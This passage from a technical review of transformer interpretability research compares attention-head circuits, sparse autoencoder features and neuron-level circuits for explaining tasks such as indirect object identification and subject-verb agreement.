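where each $s$ is $+1$ for the original signal and $-1$ for an inverted one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore has more than twice the weight of the name. The heads work largely by passing on a pointer to a place in the sentence.

The pointer comes from heads active at the second "John". Some attend directly to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If A came before B earlier in the text, they attend to B at the next A. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that retraces the circuit, explains that the repetition is detected at the second "John" because, at the last token, a head putting 0.3 of its attention on each of two Johns is indistinguishable from one putting 0.6 on a single John.

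| Class | Heads | Function on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy "Mary" to the output |
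| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The researchers found the backup heads by accident. When they removed all three name movers to check that they had found them all, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then scored the circuit on three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when mean ablation removes every head outside the circuit $C$, and let $M$ be the full model.

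- Faithfulness asks whether $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
- Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model stay alike after losing the same heads $K$, that is, whether $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K$ in the circuit. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09.
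- Minimality asks whether each head makes a difference once some other set of heads is gone. Every head did, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The completeness result is the weakest. The gap of 3.09 is nearly as large as the whole effect the circuit is meant to explain, and the sets of heads that produced it came from several classes, so they reveal little about what the circuit lacks. Faithfulness is also an easier test to pass than it looks. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads differed from the full model by only 0.1, although random removals easily showed that it was incomplete. The researchers also left the MLPs intact throughout. When every MLP after the first layer was removed, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task alone.

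If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating Mary should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Both versions have the same giver and recipient. This is a warning for the study of semantic roles, because a circuit can produce the recipient of a drink by counting names.

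### Two opposing heads in layer 10

Name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7, both in layer 10, are a real example of what the invented heads A and B illustrated. In Wang and colleagues' ablations, removing 10.0 after 9.9 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.26 to 1.91, while removing 10.7 after 11.10 raised it from 3.13 to 4.07. The sizes of these changes aren't directly comparable because different heads had already been removed in each case. But the changes have opposite signs, so measuring the whole layer would understate both heads.

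Neither head receives the other's output, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. The predictions that head 10.7 suppresses on this task come from the name movers in layer 9.

A much smaller model can develop a similar division. The TransformerLens notebook guesses that a one-layer model with only attention could not solve the task, but Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one that does, on a stripped-down version with six names and fixed positions. With a single head, the model gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 0.5. With two heads and the same total number of parameters, it was always right. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two name vectors and the other roughly their difference:

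$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}.$$

The layer's combined output shows only the push towards the right name. The division between the heads is not perfectly clean, because the second head also contributes to the sum. This division also depends on how the model receives word order. Without position information, the two heads developed similar attention patterns and accuracy fell to about 70%. Adhikari's result therefore shows that training can produce heads with distinct functions, but not that it always will.

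### From a context word to a pronoun

*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that depends more on meaning, with sentence pairs such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available". The last word determines whether "he" is Paul or George. Paul is the caller in both versions, so the experiment traces how the model uses that word to interpret "he", not how it assigns the roles in the call.

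The researchers masked the pronoun and had ALBERT, a relative of BERT that also processes the sentence in both directions, score the two names in its place. They then swapped one internal vector between the two sentences and measured

$$\log E = \log \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{right})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{wrong})} - \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{right})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{wrong})}.$$

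A positive value means the original vector was helping the model choose correctly.

For each head, they separately swapped the query, the key, the value and the head output. Swapping the value at "successful" tests whether a head takes information from that word. Swapping the keys at "Paul" and "George" tests whether information stored there affects which of the two names the head attends to. Swapping the head output tests the head's overall effect on the token that receives it. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so the effects of head 8 can be compared from layer to layer.

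Of the 64 heads, the outputs of 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer and at one kind of token. Yamakoshi and colleagues assembled a route from these heads. Heads 8 and 11 move information from the context word to neutral tokens, such as the comma before "but". Heads 45 and 53 then move it to the two names. In the last layer, head 60 attends from the masked pronoun to one of the names, and its keys there have a strong effect on the prediction. This order is approximate, because one of the reported effects of head 8 is in layer 10, after head 45's effect in layer 8.

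They also tested sentences that grammar alone can resolve, such as "They tried to call George but [mask] weren't", with the context word hidden. In one example, head 8 mainly carried information directly from the verb to the masked pronoun. Many other heads had effects in only one of the two conditions. This suggests that a head can have a general function, such as moving a cue to where the model uses it, while the route depends on the sentence.

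The evidence is narrower than for the indirect object circuit. Even the largest ALBERT model correctly resolved both sentences in only 31.5% of pairs, and the analysis focuses on these successes. Swapping heads one at a time also misses heads that can replace each other. Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that the model might use word associations as a shortcut, such as linking "tasty" with pies rather than boats, although a further analysis made this seem unlikely.

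### Heads that carry an abstract rule

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses a task in which plausibility can't help the model. Each prompt contains triples of arbitrary words that follow either the pattern ABA, as in "flow, started, flow", or the pattern ABB, and the model has to complete a new triple. Earlier work had found three stages of heads for this task. Abstraction heads represent which words in the examples are A and which are B, induction heads predict whether A or B comes next, and retrieval heads retrieve the corresponding word.

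Two kinds of prompt pair separate the stages. The first changes the rule but keeps the answer the same, so any head that has an effect must carry information about the rule. The second changes the answer under the same rule, which identifies the retrieval heads.

The main experiment copied head outputs from a donor prompt with ten examples into a prompt with fewer. With no examples, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Patching 7 induction heads and 9 retrieval heads, of the model's 208, raised this to 56%. Given the same prompt without examples, the model produced A when the donor used the ABA rule and B when it used ABB, so the patched heads determined which rule the model followed.

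The results for prompts with one ABA example include both the random-heads control and the shuffled-donor control, in which the donor follows the same rule with entirely different words.

| Accuracy (%) | No patch | Random heads | Induction heads, shuffled donor | Induction heads, matched donor | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 9.0 | 54.0 | 70.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 66.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 94.5 |
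| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 | 82.5 | 95.5 |

Patching random heads made Gemma worse but raised Llama from 59.5% to 66.5%, so Llama's 94.5% should be compared with both figures. If patching the induction heads still rescues performance with a shuffled donor, that is evidence that the heads carry the rule separately from the words. In Llama, the shuffled donor worked as well as the matched one. It produced about 69% of the matched donor's gain in Gemma and about 52% in Qwen, so the heads in those two models seem to carry something about the particular words as well.

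All three models use grouped-query attention. Llama has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so each set serves four heads. If $g(h)$ is the set that head $h$ uses, the head output is

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \, v_j^{g(h)}.$$

Each query head still has its own attention weights $A_{ij}^h$, so patching $z_i^h$ tests that head alone. If a shared key or value is overwritten instead, the effect could come from any of the four heads. The formula also limits how heads in a group can differ. If two of them attend to the same token, their outputs are identical, and only their slices of the output matrix can make their contributions differ.

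### Causal Head Gating

All of these studies needed matched prompts and a hypothesis about what to change between them. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, propose a method that needs only a dataset with the right continuations. It multiplies each head output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, so that 1 leaves the head alone and 0 removes it. The model's own weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to minimise

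$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. It raises the gates of heads that help and lowers the gates of heads that hinder, but it has no consistent effect on the gate of a head that makes no difference, which could end up at any value. The second term gives these gates a direction. Because $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate, a positive $\lambda$ pushes every gate towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ pushes it towards 0. Clipping keeps this push weak.

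Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. Starting from the fitted gates, they fit twice more, once with positive $\lambda$ and once with negative $\lambda$, which gives each head a retaining gate $G^+$ and a removing gate $G^-$.

| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

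A head that stays on under pressure to switch off is probably needed (facilitating), and one that stays off under pressure to switch on is probably harmful (interfering). The researchers checked this by ablating heads in order of their scores in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct continuation, removing interfering heads raised it, and removing irrelevant heads changed it little. On syntax questions, 25.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, and 63.0% were irrelevant by the same threshold. On mathematics questions, 52.6% were facilitating.

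The scores also agree with patching. The heads that patching identified in word tasks such as antonyms, and in the ABA and ABB task, had much higher facilitation scores than other heads. For this comparison, Nam and colleagues took each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head could be essential in one fit and irrelevant in another.

A contrastive version of the method fits gates that disable one form of a task and spare another. Nam and colleagues fitted gates on five word tasks to disable learning from examples but keep instruction following, or the reverse, then tested them on a sixth. When the test task was turning singular nouns into plurals, disabling instruction following cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0% and accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. Disabling learning from examples was less selective, cutting accuracy with examples to 0% but also accuracy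 with instructions from 98% to 21%. The two abilities use partly different heads, and the degree of overlap depends on the task. Gating alone does not show what any of those heads computes.

### Do the functions hold outside the task?

Researchers usually pick a head to study because it affects one narrow set of prompts, and they name it after what it does there, so the name may not describe what the head does on other prompts.

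Wang and colleagues tested some of their heads on random tokens repeated in the same order, where names and grammar play no part. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Two of the four induction heads were among the five that showed the induction pattern most strongly, and two of the three duplicate token heads were among the three that attended most to earlier copies of a token. The third duplicate token head, 0.10, did not attend to earlier copies at all. In ordinary text it does so when the token is a name, so its function is narrower than the label "duplicate token head" suggests.

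For 10.7 the label turned out to be too narrow. *Copy Suppression* examines this head on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its score, which helps "war". To measure how much of the head this explains, the researchers deleted everything it does except copy suppression and compared the model's predictions with those after ablating the head's direct effect entirely:

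$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}},$$

where $D$ is the average divergence from the normal predictions. The result was 76.9%. This is the best evidence that a head can have one main function across ordinary text, and it corrects the earlier account, since lowering the score of "Mary" is only one case of something more general. But 10.7 is a single head, and the researchers could not say exactly when or how strongly the suppression occurs.

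The symbolic circuit carried over only partly to a second task, in which Gemma had to continue patterns of letters. The same heads led the induction and retrieval stages, but different heads did the abstraction.

The gating results raise a harder problem, because a head's apparent role changes even when the task does not. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds. On syntax, between 68% and 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, depending on the model, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. Mathematics was more stable, with 18% to 38% facilitating in all ten. They conclude that heads may not have fixed, independent roles, and that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task.

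Redundancy accounts for some of this. If either of two heads is enough, pressure to switch gates off will leave only one on, and which one can be random. Both heads may do the same thing in every fit. Similarly, four of the eight backup name movers already behaved much like name movers before anyone removed the originals, although they mattered little until then.

Redundancy does not explain heads that switch from helping to hindering. In the smallest Llama model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating on syntax in at least one fit and 57.2% were interfering in at least one, so at least 29% must have been both. But a head can switch without changing its function. Head 10.7 lowers the logit difference on the indirect object task while the name movers are present, but Wang and colleagues found that it raised the difference slightly once they were removed, because what it suppresses depends on what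 the earlier heads have predicted. Whether the Llama heads behave the same way is unknown, because gating measures how much a head matters to the answer, not what it computes.

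## The case for sparse features as the unit of analysis

If an attention head does several unrelated jobs, naming it after one of them is misleading. This risk applies to the successor heads, number comparison heads and long-context retrieval heads that *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists, because researchers found all of them in contexts they had defined in advance.

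A piece of information may also be split across several heads, so that no single head carries all of it. Advocates of sparse features therefore propose decomposing the combined output of all the heads in a layer and treating the resulting directions as the units of analysis. A feature can then come from one head or several, and a head can contribute to many features.

### SAEs on attention outputs

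In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE for every attention layer of GPT-2 Small.

1. Run the model on web text. At each token, join the layer's twelve head outputs $z^1, \dots, z^{12}$ into one vector of 768 numbers.
2. Train an SAE to reconstruct these vectors. Most of the SAEs had 24,576 features, 32 for every dimension of the input. Those for layers 5 and 7 had twice as many.
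3. Label a feature by reading the passages that activate it, both the strongest ones and a sample of weaker ones.
4. Cut the feature's weights at the boundaries between heads, to see how much each head contributes.

The fourth step works only because the SAE receives the head outputs before the output matrix $W_O$ mixes them. The SAE receives these outputs concatenated, so it can learn features that several heads write jointly, which twelve separate SAEs, one per head, could not.

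Let $w_n$ be the encoder weights of feature $n$, and $w_n^h$ the slice that multiplies head $h$. Since each head output is a weighted average of value vectors, the activation of the feature at token $i$ is

$$f_{n,i} = \text{ReLU}\left( b_n + \sum_h w_n^h \cdot z_i^h \right) = \text{ReLU}\left( b_n + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \; w_n^h \cdot v_j^h \right).$$

Every term in the double sum belongs to one head and one source token. Kissane and colleagues call this split direct feature attribution (DFA). Summing the terms for a head gives that head's contribution, and summing the terms for a source token gives that token's contribution.

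In an invented example, a layer has three heads and a feature that is active at the end of "The panther was punched by the tiger". The bias $b_n$ is −0.8, and only three source tokens matter.

| | panther | by | tiger | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Head 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Head 3 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Token total | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

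The entry of 1.7 could come from an attention weight of 0.85 on "tiger" and a product $w_n^1 \cdot v_{\text{tiger}}^1$ of 2.0. The feature's activation is $2.3 - 0.8 = 1.5$. It comes mostly from "tiger" and mostly through head 1, although head 2 also contributes from "by" and head 3 counteracts both.

These scores apply before the ReLU, so they can differ from the effect of an ablation. Without head 1, the sum would be $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the activation would fall by 1.5 instead of 1.8. DFA also takes the attention weights as given. It can trace a feature back to "tiger", but it doesn't explain why head 1 attended to "tiger" rather than "panther", and that attention step may be where the model computes who punched whom.

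A second score needs no prompt. If $d_n^h$ is the slice of the feature's decoder column that belongs to head $h$, that head's share of the feature is

$$s_n^h = \frac{\lVert d_n^h \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_n^{h'} \rVert}.$$

A feature can depend mainly on one attention head or on several, as two examples from a small two-layer model show. One feature is active when "board" should come next because it followed the same word earlier, as with the second "black" in a text about a blackboard. A single induction head accounts for 94% of the variance in its activation. Another feature is active inside questions that begin with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in its activation. Patching those heads one at a time would probably have missed their combined effect.

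Two of the researchers rated 30 features from each layer of GPT-2 Small and found a clear pattern in 80% of them on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 is wide, from 41% to 77%.

### How many heads have a single function?

Kissane and colleagues used the decoder shares to examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they took the ten features in which it had the largest share and checked whether they were related. All ten were related for 14 heads. The other 130 heads, or 90%, each had at least one feature that didn't fit, which is the basis of the estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

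The researchers tested head 10.2 without an SAE to check that the features reflect something real about the heads. The head's top features suggested two unrelated functions: copying a digit from earlier in the text and predicting the random-looking characters at the end of a shortened web address. The researchers built a dataset for each function and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 increased the model's prediction error the most on both datasets.

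The estimate for the whole model is less secure than that test. Ten features per head is a small sample, so a head that looks single-purpose may have other functions among its lower-ranked features, which would push the true share of polysemantic heads above 90%. The estimate also depends on which features count as related. Eight of the 130 heads labelled polysemantic had only one or two features that didn't fit, and counting those heads as single-purpose lowers the share to 85%. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic or setting of the text. The annotator labelled it polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, though Kissane and colleagues concede that it could plausibly be called a general context head.

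A head that performs one operation on many different words will contribute to many different features. In the two-layer model, 450 of the 586 features selected as coming mainly from one induction head passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 control features. Anyone who knows about induction would recognise the same operation in ten of these features, but ten features from a head with a less familiar operation could easily look like ten unrelated jobs.

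Even a polysemantic head may do only one thing on a narrow set of prompts. If head 10.2 only copied digits on some task, "digit copier" would be an accurate name for it on that task. The estimate is a reason not to apply such names to the head on other text.

### Long and short prefixes

GPT-2 Small has several induction heads that appear to do the same thing, and SAE features helped tell two of them apart. The top features of head 5.1 were mostly active when at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, as in "A B C … A B", where C should come next. Head 5.5 also responded to a single repeated token.

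Kissane and colleagues confirmed this with attention weights alone. On random repeated tokens, they measured how much attention each head paid to the token that induction would predict. Head 5.1's attention was below 0.3 when one token matched and rose to over 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5's was already 0.7 with a single match. They then took real passages with two matching tokens and replaced the earlier one, leaving only one match. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

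Features were a successful source of hypotheses here, but they revealed that different heads do different jobs, so the result supports the idea that heads specialise as much as it supports the SAE.

### Before or after "and"

The indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues found relies on a signal about the position of the first "John", but they could not determine what the signal represents. Kissane and colleagues decomposed the output of attention layer 5 at the second "John" into features and set them to zero one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but zeroing a feature lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 for only three of them.

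All three features are active on repeated words, but they differ in where the word first occurred. One is active if it came after "and", as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other two are active if it came before "and", as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Head 5.5 is the main source of all three. Its attention pattern would look like plain induction in either case, but its output differs.

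The researchers again tested the idea without using features. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They defined 0% as the logit difference when those attention outputs are set to zero.

| Change to the prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two Johns, but the same side of "and" | 93% |
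| "and" replaced by "alongside" | 43% |
| "and" replaced by "plus" | 68% |
| "and" replaced by "including" | 29% |

Changing almost everything except which side of "and" the name was on did less damage than changing the word "and" itself. The claim that this side alone determines the positional signal is somewhat stronger than the results support, since between 29% and 68% survived without "and". Some of what survived may come from the circuit's other signal, the name itself, which the change leaves intact.

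The same features also complicate the label "S-inhibition", which Wang and colleagues gave to the heads that steer attention away from "John". Kissane and colleagues decomposed the influence of one of these heads, 8.6, on name mover 9.9's attention to the name after "and". The features reduce this attention when the name is John and increase it when the name is Mary, so the head promotes the right name on some prompts as well as inhibiting the wrong one on others. Eight pairs of features explain 62% of the variance in these attention scores across 100 prompts.

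The circuit therefore depends on which side of a conjunction a name was on, as well as counting names. Knowing the side would not help with a tiger and a panther.

### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended the approach from single layers to circuits. They used SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of two models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B, and rewrote each activation as

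$$x = \sum_n f_n d_n + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Including $\varepsilon$ makes the equation exact, so replacing every activation by its decomposition does not change the model's output. Each feature activation at each token becomes a node in a graph, and so does each error term.

The next step estimates each node's effect on a metric $M$. For a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", $M$ compares the scores of a singular and a plural verb. Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a node's value with its value from the other prompt. They blend the node's two values in ten steps, whereas EAP-IG blends the token embeddings. Nodes whose average estimate exceeds a threshold form the circuit. They use a similar estimate to select the connections between these nodes.

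Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. In the hardest, the model reads "The athlete that the managers like" and must prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. They defined faithfulness as

$$\frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full}) - M(\varnothing)},$$

where $M(C)$ is the average metric when mean ablation removes every node outside the circuit, and $M(\varnothing)$ is the metric when it removes every node. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

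| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and error nodes that account for most of the performance | 100 | 500 |
| Neurons needed for half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in the circuit chosen for close reading | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The researchers evaluated only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. They also tested the model with the circuit removed. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes was enough to destroy performance on the task, while doing the same damage by ablating neurons required hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

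In the circuits examined closely, some features respond to the number of the main subject, and others promote verbs of the matching number. Others respond to the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its number. Both models use much the same features when a prepositional phrase separates the subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

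This account is easier for a person to follow than a list of head numbers, but the circuits it describes reproduce only about a fifth of the models' performance. The indirect object circuit reproduced far more, though on a different task and with every MLP left in place. The features also track grammar rather than semantic roles. In that sentence, the verb agrees with the athlete even though the managers do the liking.

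### Editing a classifier

If each feature represents one thing, someone should be able to read a circuit, remove the features that don't belong and get a predictable result. Marks and colleagues tried this with short professional biographies. They trained a classifier on top of each model to distinguish professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels alone couldn't determine whether the classifier should use profession or gender.

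Their method, Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), computes the classifier's circuit and has a person judge each feature's relevance. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant to profession, some because they promoted language associated with women. They judged 43 of the 46 features in the Gemma circuit irrelevant. They set these features to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the final layer on the same biased data. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in both professions.

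| Accuracy (%) | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons removed using test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
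| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The gender column measures how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four groups (male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses) has the lowest accuracy. After SHIFT and retraining, both classifiers were nearly as good as ones trained on balanced data. Removing random features had almost no effect.

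This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because the researchers made a prediction from the labels and the test data confirmed it. But the labels only had to be good enough to separate gender from profession, which requires less than a full account of how the classifier works. Those two properties are also easy to recognise in a list of example passages, and agent and patient may not be as easy.

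### Reconstruction error

The error term $\varepsilon$ is the most direct objection to using sparse features as the unit of analysis. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes from their circuits, performance fell sharply, and adding more features did not restore it. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Each error node is also a whole vector, so a few nodes in a 100-node circuit may carry much information that nobody can interpret. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the comparison with single neurons unfair.

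Kissane and colleagues met the same limit on the task with Mary and John. They replaced each attention layer's output in turn with its SAE reconstruction. The logit difference hardly changed in layers 1 to 6 but dropped noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. In the last three layers it rose, and the model's overall predictions changed a lot. The researchers suspect that the SAEs for those three layers lack features for the heads that lower the score of "Mary". The S-inhibition heads and the name movers are all in layers 7 to 10, so the researchers could not explain the complete circuit in terms of features.

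Standard quality scores can make the error look smaller than it is. The usual measure is the share of loss recovered,

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction loss with the reconstruction in place, with the original activation, or with zeros. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the SAE raises it to 3.1 and zeroing an attention layer raises it to 3.5. The score is 80%, which is typical of the SAEs for GPT-2 Small. If zeroing the residual stream raised the loss to 8.0, the same increase of 0.1 would score 98%.

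Defenders of sparse features can reply that the error is at least visible. Marks and colleagues keep it in the circuit, where it shows what their explanation doesn't cover. Kissane and colleagues found that ablating the error term in layer 5 had little effect compared with ablating the three features about "and". That result supports conclusions about only one layer on one task, so every new use needs the same check.

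### The size and training of the SAE

The features an SAE can find also depend on its size. In the two-layer model, the 586 induction candidates made up about 5% of the active features in an SAE with 16,384 features. The model's vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens, and Kissane and colleagues point out that larger models may need extremely wide SAEs if they have many families with one feature for each token. They offer a similar explanation for the poor results in late layers, where a feature may concern a single name that appears too rarely for the SAE to learn the feature. Larger SAEs also create problems, since one feature can split into several narrower ones.

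Training also involves a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and nobody knows how many features should be active at a time. Marks and colleagues note that the labels may also differ between annotators and between tasks.

The best reply is to use the SAE to form a hypothesis and then test it by other means, as Kissane and colleagues did for the two induction heads, the position of "and", and the two jobs of head 10.2. Those results would hold even if someone trained a different SAE. The estimate that 90% of heads are polysemantic has this kind of independent support for only one head.

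### Features as rules

Labels that come from a feature's strongest examples have a further weakness, because examples don't show what would have switched the feature off. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, propose to derive rules from the model's weights. They begin with SAE features of a head's input and ask how these combine to activate a feature of its output. With $d_k$ and $d_q$ as the directions of two input features and $u$ as the encoder direction of the output feature, the two relevant scores are

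$$\text{value}(k) = u^{\top} W_V d_k, \qquad \text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K d_k.$$

If both are positive, the output feature tends to be active when $k$ appeared earlier and $q$ is present now. For example, one first-layer feature is active at "then" when the text contains an earlier "If". Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule.

An absence rule involves a third feature $k'$ that attracts more attention than $k$ but has a negative value score. Since a head's attention weights add up to one, attention to $k'$ reduces attention to $k$, and the output feature weakens. One feature seems to mark the ends of web addresses, but an earlier "twitter" suppresses it. Its top examples would all be web addresses, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the exception. Counting rules depend on how often a word has occurred. For example, a feature in the first layer becomes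 more active as "games" is repeated.

For most of the GPT-2 Small features tested, about 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to separate passages that strongly activated the feature from passages that didn't activate it, which is easier than predicting weak activations. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fit them less well. It is unclear how common absence rules are, because the paper gives the share of features with a suppressing partner as over a fourth, over a third and a majority in different places. In a separate test on the first layer, inserting the suppressing word lowered the activation.

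Researchers could misinterpret a semantic-role feature in this way. A feature that fires on the verb in active-voice sentences might seem to mark a preceding agent when it actually depends on the absence of "was". Its top examples would look the same in either case.

Friedman and colleagues still use sparse features. Their rules have SAE features as both inputs and outputs, so the rules inherit the SAEs' reconstruction error, and the researchers suggest that other decompositions might suit attention better. They also trained a separate SAE for each head, which makes the rules simpler but leaves out features that several heads share. Despite these limits, the rules begin to explain the attention pattern, which DFA treats as fixed.

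### Sparse circuits of ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute the comparison that made features look much more compact than neurons. An MLP computes a long vector of hidden activations $h$, then multiplies it by a matrix to produce its output, $W_{\text{out}} h$. Earlier work on feature circuits, including that of Marks and colleagues, took the entries of the output as neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues used the entries of $h$. The nonlinear function that produces $h$ acts on each entry separately, which is a reason to expect training to give single entries a meaning. That reason does not apply to the entries of the output, which are mixtures of the entries of $h$.

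They repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at comparable quality, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. They closed the remaining gap by using RelP, a different estimate of each neuron's importance. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a derivative of the metric, but it computes the derivative in a simplified copy of the model that treats the attention weights, the normalisation scale and the gates inside the MLPs as constants. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They evaluated the circuits in the original model, so the simplification affected only the choice of neurons.

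The neurons were also partly interpretable. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Weakening the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

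Neurons have no reconstruction error and need no extra training, so this result removes much of the advantage that Marks and colleagues reported. But it doesn't show that neurons are as easy to interpret as SAE features. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and their account of the Dallas example covers only 23 of the 257 neurons. The comparison also used SAEs of a single width, eight times the size of their input.

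The argument is much weaker for attention. A head output $z$ passes through no nonlinearity that acts on each entry separately, so we have no comparable reason to expect single entries to be meaningful. The alternatives to a sparse feature here are still the whole head or a direction that researchers find by other means.

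## The case that roles are bindings between words and positions

On the third view, researchers should look for features that represent a word paired with its role. Separate features for "tiger", "panther", "agent" and "patient" would all be active in both "The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther punched the tiger", so they would not show which animal punched the other. A network that represents these pairs need not have a separate feature for each role.

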